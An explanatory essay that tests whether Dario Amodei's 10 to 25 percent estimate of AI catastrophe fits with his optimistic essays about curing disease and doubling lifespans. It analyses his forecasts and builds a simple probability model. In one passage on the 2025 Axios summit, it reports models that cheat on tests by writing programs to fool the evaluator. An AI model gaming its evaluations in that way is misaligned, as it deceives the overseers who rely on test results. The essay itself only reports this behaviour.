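# Dario Amodei's AI Catastrophe Estimates and His Optimistic Essays: Are They Consistent?

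## Amodei's risk figures and his essays on AI

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since 2023 he has told interviewers that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of going catastrophically wrong. He has also written at length about its potential benefits, including that sufficiently capable AI could cure most diseases and perhaps double human lifespans within about a decade of its arrival. Whether these views are consistent became a practical question in 2026, when Amodei called on companies and governments to slow down the technology his own company sells.

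Amodei came to AI from biology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he first looked for better treatments for major diseases and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that search. He worked at Baidu and Google, then in 2016 joined OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT. There he worked on scaling laws, which predict that a language model will improve as its developers add data and computing power. According to the Bloomberg documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he, his sister Daniela and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. He says he left mainly because he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and less because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic presented itself from the start as the safety-conscious AI company. By June 2026 its valuation was close to a trillion dollars,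 and *The making of Anthropic* gives November 19, 2026 as the date of its stock market listing. Amodei therefore has a large financial stake in the technology he warns about.

His 10 to 25 percent is what AI researchers informally call a p(doom), or probability of doom. People use the term differently. Axios' *Amodei on AI*, a news report from September 2025, uses it to mean the chance that AI destroys humanity. A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" for several kinds of catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping their makers' control. The same article includes other people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks the chance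 of extinction within the next decade is above 10 percent. Amodei's top figure is higher than any of these, but it covers a broader outcome than extinction, so he is not necessarily the most pessimistic of them.

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei's hopes and fears both concern a specific kind of system. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls it "powerful AI" because he dislikes the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he defines it by six properties.

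The "powerful AI" Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult codebase from scratch. It can do anything a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and do it better than the most capable people. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The resources used to train it are enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except where the physical world or slow software limits it. The copies can work separately on unrelated problems or together on one. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses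 in a datacenter".

The definition also determines when Amodei's forecasts begin. In the 2024 essay they cover the five to ten years after such a system exists. He declined to argue about when that would be, saying only that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. By January 2026 he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". That period starts from the time of writing, so he seems by then to have thought that powerful AI had arrived or very nearly had.

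*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, repeats the 2024 definition in full and adds that this level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him. He considers the same AI capable of both the cures and the catastrophe, so the two views can't be reconciled by supposing that he expects the cures from a modest, tame kind of AI and the catastrophe from a much stronger one.

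### The figures, 2023 to 2026

On July 10, 2023, at the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah, Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* asked Amodei about existential risk. Amodei sorted the dangers by date. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within a couple of years, he thought, people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that were good at science and biology. Later, there would be systems that act in the world and that nobody can easily stop, and these could eventually threaten human existence. Kahn then asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei gave his first risk figure as a qualification to an optimistic answer. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he guessed things would "go really well", but saw "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

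The range that people now quote comes from *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast, on October 6, 2023. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), an article on a conservative American media-criticism site, quotes Amodei's answer without the question. He put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhat 10 to 25 percent", and the chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine" at 75 to 90 percent. The article's headline turned this into a one-in-four chance of AI "Destroying Humans", which uses the top of his range and treats a civilizational catastrophe, which many people might survive, as extinction.

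Amodei's 25 percent estimate became widely known at the Axios AI+ DC Summit on September 17, 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term" but gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well". Axios noted that he had given the 25 percent figure before.

Three dangers came up around that answer: jobs, national security, and AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. On jobs, Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports Amodei saying that white-collar work could disappear within one to five years and push unemployment into double digits, and suggesting a tax on AI companies to pay for support. On autonomous AI, he and his co-founder Jack Clark, on stage with him, discussed models that cheat on their tests by writing programs to fool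 the evaluator. They also discussed the company's research into reading a model's motives from its internal workings, which Clark compared to an MRI scan. The article has a heading on national security but little discussion of it, though TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* mentions his opposition to selling advanced American chips to China. Neither article reports him dividing the 25 percent among the three dangers, and it is unclear whether "really, really badly" includes mass unemployment, which would be a very different order of disaster from losing control of AI. The Windows Central headline attached the 25 percent to job losses and security risks, which is a bigger claim than anything in the quotation.

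Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang for Bloomberg's *The Circuit*. Chang asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, and the conversation soon turned to the odds of catastrophe. According to the summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational collapse" and argued that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it. *Dario Amodei's full picture*, the AI Corner newsletter's digest of the companion documentary, quotes his response to a comparison with an airplane that had a one-in-four chance of crashing, which nobody would board. He said that "25% is too high" and that the aim is to make it "much, much lower".

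Amodei more likely held one loose range throughout, with the 2025 audience hearing its upper end, than raised his estimate over time. His figures were 10 to 20 percent, then 10 to 25, then a flat 25, but in the June 2026 interview he returned to the 2023 range. Journalists have mostly repeated the upper figure, and Axios was still citing 25 percent as his number in September 2026.

Amodei does not appear to have published a model or calculation behind any of these figures. He gave each one aloud, as a round number, in reply to an interviewer, and he attached no date to it in any of the quoted answers, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a stated decade. His descriptions of the outcomes also vary. In July 2023 the bad outcome was that things "go wrong", which could cover much more than the civilization-scale failure he described that October. The good outcome was "everything goes fine" in 2023,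 a modest standard, and "really, really well" in 2025, a demanding one. Both times his two numbers add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a merely mediocre future. Axios suggests that inside an AI company a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, and that is probably the fairest way to read Amodei's numbers too. His figures show that he considers catastrophe a real possibility but less likely than not, and they are too imprecise to support much calculation beyond that.

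### The essays

Amodei's written work is more careful than his interviews. Five essays matter here.

- October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei wrote it to describe what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right", partly because people had taken him for a pessimist. He explained that he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future.
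- January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on January 26, called it a sequel to the 2024 essay. Its purpose was to map the dangers and begin a plan against them. Amodei sorted them into AI with hostile aims of its own, misuse by people who want to destroy, misuse by people who want to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change.
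- June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, set out what governments should do, on the grounds that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. The proposals run from compulsory safety testing of the most advanced models, on the pattern of aircraft, to taxes, drug approval, civil liberties and an alliance of democracies.
- September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, dates it to a Saturday, which was September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work has time to catch up.
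- November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Here Amodei outlined the legislation he would like to see for the companies building the most advanced AI.

None of the four 2026 essays appears to contain a new probability of catastrophe. In January Amodei wrote that nothing in his essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but he judged informally that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He also rejected the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power over humans. He did not think theory made this outcome "even probable". He called it a real risk with a "measurable probability" but gave no figure. He distrusted the theoretical argument because, in his view, people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often tidy reasoning about it turns out wrong. The same problem would make it hard for him to derive a precise figure of his own.

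The November essay comes closest to explaining what Amodei's risk figures mean. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on what governments require of them, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, his 25 percent is partly a forecast of how governments and companies, including his own, will behave, and it could change a great deal without any change in the technology.

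Amodei has expressed optimism and given warnings during the same years and to the same audiences, including within single interviews and essays. On the 2023 podcast he went straight from his odds of catastrophe to curing cancer and treating mental illness. Fortune (2025) quotes him claiming that he and Anthropic have often done "a better job of articulating the benefits of AI" than people who call themselves optimists. In the June 2026 interview he looked forward to a "century of scientific and medical progress", said that he was "increasingly optimistic", and some forty minutes later repeated his 10 to 25 percent estimate. He opened the September essay, which asks the industry to slow down, with the hope of curing most major diseases, and mentioned that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years afterward.

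## What the 2024 essay predicts, and how sure it is

Amodei's 2024 essay assumes that somebody has built powerful AI and that nobody has lost control of it or used it to do enormous harm. His forecasts are therefore conditional on everything going right, and he gives none of them a numerical probability. He describes them as guesses that may be wrong in most details, though he also says he means them "earnestly and sincerely".

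### Returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to labor or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of it while other inputs stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

Amodei finds it implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also finds it implausible that a shortage of data or the slowness of society would leave AI with almost nothing to add. He expects AI's effect to vary by field, depending on five things that limit what intelligence can do.

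- The physical world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at fixed rates, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, and smarter physicists would face the same shortage.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. When three bodies in space pull on one another, tiny errors of measurement grow so quickly that a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
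- People set limits through laws, habits and governments, and a well-behaved AI would respect them. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

All of these limits except physical law can loosen over time. AI might invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less later.

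The forecast could be too cautious as well as too bold. Some readers who expect much faster change think Amodei takes the limits too seriously. His forecasts concern AI somewhat better than the best human scientists, and his argument doesn't show that progress would stop there. Far smarter systems might find ways around obstacles that look fixed today, for instance by building robots that run experiments much faster than people can. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the same limits would weaken the effect. He adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb "without extreme turbulence".

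### From one discovery a year to a compressed century

Amodei argues that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, directing robots or human technicians to carry them out, and inventing new ways of measuring. He is responding to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for them, because it can analyze their data but not improve it.

Amodei writes that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques that let scientists measure or change living things precisely, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that powerful AI would supply the talent. At ten times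 the usual rate, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

The prediction depends mostly on the tenfold figure, which Amodei supports with observations about past discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries came years later than they could have. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small ones that nobody thought promising, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

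These observations fit Amodei's conclusion but don't establish it. He considers only the discoveries that succeeded, and equally clever people may have spent their careers on ideas that failed. He also mentions delays caused by a lack of support from other scientists, as with mRNA vaccines. That is the kind of human constraint he lists himself, and cleverer researchers would not necessarily have overcome it. The observations also don't show that the factor is ten rather than three or thirty, and Amodei calls the number a guess.

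The result also depends on how much of biology follows from the big discoveries. If they accounted for half of all progress and AI sped up nothing else, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years would yield roughly 28 to 55 years' worth. Amodei estimates 50 to 100 years' worth because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from these discoveries, and because he expects AI to do the ordinary work as well.

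Amodei is "very skeptical" of a century of progress in a single year, because extra intelligence cannot remove every delay. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and scientists must repeat the cycle of experiment and revision some minimum number of times. Meeting the one-year deadline would require animal experiments and newly designed instruments to work on the first attempt. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he admits this may sound absurd. That would be a speed-up of at least a hundredfold, so he objects mainly to the one-year deadline. After the unavoidable delays, many projects could finish at about the same time.

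Clinical trials look like the hardest delay to shorten. Amodei attributes part of the delay to bureaucracy, but he thinks trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a very large trial can demonstrate so small a benefit. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. Drugs that plainly work go faster, and regulators cleared the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months. Amodei allows about a year for each drug and a few attempts, which would fit within 5 to 10 years.

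However, the vaccines are a favorable example. People catch the disease within weeks or months during a pandemic, so a trial soon shows whether a vaccine works. Even an excellent drug for preventing Alzheimer's in healthy people could take many years to test. Amodei sees the same difficulty with drugs against aging, and hopes AI will produce animal models, cell models or simulations that better predict what happens in people.

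### The health forecasts

Amodei made his list of medical forecasts by asking what human scientists would achieve in a century and predicting that it will happen sooner. He says he used no rigorous method and that the list will "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

| Condition | Forecast for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains could hold out |
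| Cancer | Cuts of 95 percent or more in deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening; cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
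| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | None specific; he thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
| Aging | A human lifespan of about 150 years | Researchers may not be able to confirm it within the period |

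Amodei bases his cancer forecast on death rates, which have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades. He infers that human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2 percent a year, the death rate would fall by about 87 percent in 100 years and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 percent. The trend therefore supports "most cancer", but the 95 percent figure assumes faster progress. He suggests possible sources of that progress, including drugs that catch cancer in its infancy and treatments fitted to the genome of each tumor.

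Amodei offers no comparable trend for mental illness. He guesses that without AI, scientists would learn to cure or prevent most of it within a century, and then applies the same compression. He says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease, and his own neuroscience work was building probes to study small groups of neurons. This forecast is as bold as the one for cancer, but he gives much less evidence for it.

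### Living to 150

The lifespan forecast is the most radical of the set, and Amodei argues for it mainly by extending a trend. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled during the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75, so it would be "on trend" for a compressed 21st century to double it again, to 150.

Life expectancy is the average age at death that a group of newborns would reach if death rates at each age stayed as they are now, so it can rise without adults living longer. If 40 of every 100 babies die at age 1 and the other 60 people live to 66, life expectancy is 40. If doctors save all the babies and they also live to 66, life expectancy rises to 66, although no adult lives longer than before. Much of the 20th century's gain came from preventing childhood deaths, and rich countries cannot repeat it because they have few such deaths left to prevent. Going from 75 to 150 would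 mean slowing aging itself. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122, according to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper on the ethics of longer lives. With a life expectancy of 150, the average person would live 28 years longer than she did.

Amodei concedes that the interventions will differ from those that prevented "(mostly childhood) premature deaths", and says only that a change of this size has a precedent. In a footnote, he argues that any smooth trend in something complex is, seen from a distance, the sum of very different components, so human science would probably find some way to continue this one. As biological evidence, he cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and turtles that live for 200 years.

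The trend is weaker than the footnote implies. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a review of aging research, puts American life expectancy at about 45 in 1900 and over 77 now, and reports that its yearly rate of increase has fallen from about 0.3 percent fifty years ago to about 0.05 percent recently. Doubling in a century takes about 0.7 percent a year. At 0.3 percent, a hundred years of progress would take Americans from 77 to about 104, and at 0.05 percent to about 81. Compressing the century would bring these gains sooner but wouldn't make them larger. Only the average rate for the whole 20th century gives a figure close to 150, and that average includes the decades when saving children accounted for much of the increase.

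The strongest published case against radical life extension, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, appeared in *Nature Aging* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois in Chicago, and his colleagues studied several of the longest-lived countries from 1990 to 2019. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the aging researcher William Mair explains that average life expectancy in these countries rose while maximum lifespan did not change. The physician Peter Attia reads the data as showing deaths concentrated in an ever narrower range of ages as more people approach a fixed limit. According to TIME, Olshansky's explanation is that clean water, vaccines, drugs and surgery have already provided most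 of the benefit they can.

The *Nature Aging* paper concludes that at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100. According to sportärztezeitung, a German sports medicine magazine, it also concludes that radical life extension is unlikely this century unless medicine can considerably slow the biological processes of aging.

Defenders of life extension focus on that condition. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, an article on Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longevity research, concedes that past results were poor and blames the old approach of treating the diseases of old age one by one. It argues that researchers now target aging itself, so past trends are a poor guide to what they will achieve. The article also admits that none of the new therapies is widely used in patients yet. Ottsjo, who writes a newsletter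 on longevity, argues that the study contains no evidence for the claim in its title, since it describes past mortality and cannot show what future treatments will do.

History gives the defenders some support. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a January 2026 paper on slowing life-expectancy gains, notes that many experts in the 1960s thought mortality had little further to fall once medicine had nearly wiped out communicable diseases. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large new gains. Researchers have also proposed upper limits to human longevity several times, with sound arguments, and people have later lived past them. This is close to Amodei's point that different components add up to a smooth trend. But the heart disease gains added only a few years to life expectancy, and nothing in that history resembles a gain of 75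 years.

Animal results are more dramatic. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favor of extending life, cites an experiment that nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene. It also cites reprogramming, which resets old cells toward a younger state and has lengthened the remaining lives of aged animals. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* is much more doubtful about using reprogramming in people. One of its authors, a specialist in cancer cell biology, thinks it would be extremely hard to strike the right balance when reprogramming all of an adult's cells, and the paper predicts serious side effects from attempts to inhibit aging.

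The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Olshansky accepts that slowing aging would change everything, and Amodei predicts that AI will make it possible. But the *Nature Aging* paper removes Amodei's main argument, that a lifespan of 150 years would continue the existing trend. Without it, his forecast depends on animal studies and faith in the returns to intelligence, which is much weaker support than he has for his predictions about cancer.

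Amodei also suggests that people who reach 150 may attain "escape velocity", with medicine adding years to their lives faster than they use them up. The idea is an old one in longevity research. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) rejected the view that medicine could add only about 30 percent to human life, arguing that modest successes often lead to advances far beyond expectation. Amodei says there is "no guarantee" that escape velocity is biologically possible. He also concedes that nobody may know by the end of the 5 to 10 years whether human lifespan has doubled, since people have to grow old before anyone can check, which makes the doubling the hardest of his health forecasts to test.

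### Poverty, democracy and work

Outside medicine, Amodei is less confident because more depends on how people behave. On poverty, he is most hopeful about getting new treatments to poor countries. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. International campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, and some advances, such as a one-time malaria vaccine, would be much easier to distribute than current treatments.

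He is less sure about economic growth. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century, and he imagines AI helping governments match that rate. New technology spreading by itself might add another 10 percent, for a total of 20. He calls this a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. It would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, up to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At 20 percent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so even in the dream scenario catching up would take the full ten years, and the region's rapid population growth would delay it further.

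Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to advance peace and democracy by its nature, as he thinks it will advance health. Conflict has two sides and AI can assist both. It could also improve propaganda and surveillance, which help dictators. He considers the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips and restricting its rivals' access to them. The coalition would use that lead for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that join it. If this works, he has some hope that AI will then favor democracy everywhere. He admits that his ideas for improving democratic government, such as AI that helps courts be more impartial, are rather vague.

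Amodei has no clear answer about the future of work. He worries less about people losing meaning, since they already enjoy many things that others do better, and more about how they will earn a living. He thinks people will keep their jobs for a while by doing whatever AI does relatively badly or expensively, even if it is better than they are at everything. Eventually AI will become so cheap and capable that this stops working. He mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but suspects it would be only a small part of the solution, and expects an economic system that nobody has yet imagined well.

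"If everything goes right" therefore means much more than avoiding a disaster. Someone has to pay to deliver the cures, democracies have to keep a lead and use it wisely, and societies have to invent a new way of sharing income. Amodei himself says the good world will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle", so he is less optimistic than the cures alone suggest.

### How the forecast changed in 2026

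Amodei kept his dates but dropped some of his conditions. In October 2024 he remarked that, on an aggressive timeline for AI, the medical advances could come 7 to 12 years from then, between late 2031 and late 2036. In September 2026 he gave 5 to 10 years, counted from the time of writing instead of from the arrival of powerful AI, which is almost exactly the same window.

In January 2026, Amodei kept the main condition but widened the forecast. He wrote that a society that dealt with the risks would "likely" get a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade, whereas his 2024 essay had forecast this only for biology and neuroscience. He also recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible. In 2024, the 20 percent was a dream scenario for developing countries, but in 2026 he used the range to discuss economies in general, including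 one in which a few people own much of the wealth. He also had a new worry about medical progress. Attempts to make people more intelligent, for example, might also make them unstable or hungry for power.

Amodei made the boldest version of his prediction that November. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traces the remark to Anthropic's roadshow video, part of its pitch to investors before listing on the stock market. The article points out that the 2024 essay tied the timing to powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease. For Alzheimer's the goal was prevention, with doubts about helping people who already have it, and for heart disease it was only better treatment. "Relics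 of the past" goes beyond both. In 2024 Amodei also wrote that too much time spent "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments, is bad for the soul, and gave this as a reason for saying little about AI's benefits. The 2024 essay is therefore a better guide to his considered view than the video.

Evidence from patients is still thin. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports that Amodei expects AI to speed up drug design and cancer genetics, but this is also a forecast. One of the clearer clinical results so far is for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out about 98 milliliters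 more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug works. The result also fits Amodei's account of the limits, because AI helped with the thinking but the company still had to recruit patients, treat them and wait. A tenfold speed-up in medicine would require those later stages to go faster too, which one promising drug cannot show.

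## Whether the optimism and the risk figures contradict each other

Amodei's optimism and his risk figures don't contradict each other. In the 2024 essay he describes what powerful AI could do for people "if everything goes right", and in interviews he estimates how likely it is that things go wrong. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation would cure her completely and that one patient in ten dies during it, and she needs to know both to decide whether to have it.

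Some arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let r be the chance of catastrophe. Let q be the delivery probability, meaning the chance that the promised benefits arrive, given that no catastrophe happens. For the very good world to come about, people have to avoid the catastrophe and then deliver the benefits, so its probability is

(1 − r) × q

Amodei has put r, the probability of catastrophe, between 0.10 and 0.25. He does not appear to have given a value for q, the probability of a very good future if there is no catastrophe, but 0.8 seems a fair assumption for someone as hopeful as he is. The probability of a very good future is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 at the top of his risk range and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the bottom. Someone who accepts his highest risk figure can still think a very good future more likely than not, provided that q is above two-thirds.

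| Chance of catastrophe (r) | Delivery probability (q) | Very good world | No catastrophe, but the benefits fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If q, the chance of a good outcome once disaster is avoided, is 0.8, there is a 15 to 18 percent chance that the world avoids disaster but still disappoints, for instance because drug trials stay slow or poor countries never get the cures. TechRadar read the 2025 figures similarly, as a bet on the 75 percent by Amodei, who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

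### What a contradiction would look like

If a catastrophe would prevent the cures Amodei predicts, then anyone who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance can give the cures at most a 75 percent chance. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the limit is 90 percent. Amodei would contradict himself only if he predicted the cures without assuming that catastrophe is avoided, and with more confidence than this limit allows.

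In the 2024 essay, Amodei rarely predicts AI's benefits without qualification. He writes that the development of AI and many of its benefits "seems inevitable", which on its own would clash with any serious risk figure, but he adds in the same sentence that the risks might derail everything. Later, when he lists the limits on what intelligence can do, he assumes an AI that shares human values, and remarks that with any other kind "we're back to talking about risks".

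His remark in Anthropic's investor video of November 2026 comes closer to a contradiction. He said that four major kinds of illness would be relics of the past in "I think, less than a decade", and the quoted words contain no condition. This contradicts even his lowest risk figure if he was 95 percent sure, but not if "I think" meant something like 70 percent. A promotional video can't be expected to be that precise, but its listeners are also the least likely to supply the missing condition.

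Amodei would also contradict himself if he thought disaster was certain. In his January 2026 essay, he calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He objects to treating AI risk as a kind of religion, and in a footnote he compares this with his 2024 objection to people who talk about AI as salvation. He thinks both kinds of prophecy are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

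His spoken odds conflict more clearly with the 2024 essay, which is the more pessimistic of the two. In September 2025 he gave odds of 25 percent for "really, really badly" and 75 percent for "really, really well", which leaves nothing in between and amounts to setting q at 1. In the essay, however, he wrote that he did not know whether the world he described was "realistic", and that the triumph of liberal democracy was "perhaps not even likely". His good world includes that triumph, so if the triumph is less likely than not, the good world is too, whatever the values of r and q.

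Amodei can consistently hold both views only if "really, really well" leaves out some of what he hoped for in the 2024 essay, and it probably does. On stage he was dividing the future into two outcomes for an interviewer, while in the essay he was describing everything he would like to happen. That would mean the 75 percent is not his estimate for the world the essay describes, and he seems to have given no estimate for that.

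### When the cures arrive and things still go badly

The formula treats catastrophe and the good world as separate outcomes, but in some of the bad outcomes Amodei describes, AI also does much of what he hopes for.

The economy is the clearest case of Amodei expecting benefits and harm together. In the economic section of his January 2026 essay, he assumes that people have solved the security problems and that AI "simply participates peacefully in the global economy". He still repeats his forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even as it speeds up growth and science. He argues that farm workers could move to factories when machines took over the fields, but AI covers so many mental skills at once that someone who loses a first job in finance may find similar jobs in consulting and law gone too. AI also improves quickly at the tasks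 it still does badly, which closes the gaps that people usually fill.

He is equally worried about who will own the wealth AI creates. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP in the Gilded Age, a share that would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies earning around $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He fears that people that rich could control government policy, and that ordinary citizens would lose their influence once the economy no longer needed their work. He told Bloomberg's Emily Chang much the same in June 2026, describing a possible combination of "very fast GDP growth and high unemployment" (*Inside Anthropic*, 2026).

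The last group of risks in the January essay covers harms that could follow from the technology's success. Longer lives and greater intelligence might arrive too fast for people to handle. AI systems might watch a person's every move and tell them exactly what to do, giving them a "good" life without freedom or any pride in it. In an early 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, excerpted in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’*, Amodei wondered whether only a small distance separates the good ending from "some of the subtle bad endings". He compared the difference to eating or not eating a particular fruit in a garden.

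One more term in the formula allows for this overlap. Let c be the chance that the medical breakthroughs arrive even though things go badly. The chance of the breakthroughs is then

(1 − r) × q + r × c

With r at 0.25, q at 0.8 and c at 0.4, this comes to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The chance of the very good world is still 0.6. The extra 0.1 comes from worlds where doctors can cure most cancers but something else has gone terribly wrong.

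The overlap makes Amodei's positions easier to reconcile, because he could consistently give the cures a probability above 75 percent while keeping his 25 percent risk estimate. It also makes the 25 percent harder to interpret. If it includes mass unemployment, much of it may be the chance of a society that is rich and healthy but unhappy. If it covers only the collapse of civilization, mass unemployment falls within the other 75 percent, among the futures he called really good.

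Amodei's views on jobs suggest that he does not count ordinary job loss as part of the catastrophe. In January 2026 he wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" workers adapting to AI roughly as they adapted to earlier machines, so he presumably thinks a rough adjustment is more likely than not. If a rough adjustment were enough to make things go "really, really badly", his risk figure would have to be above 50 percent. He must either leave most job disruption out of the figure or expect governments to keep it from becoming a disaster. He proposes remedies, including taxes and better data on which jobs are disappearing, but describes them as ways to buy time.

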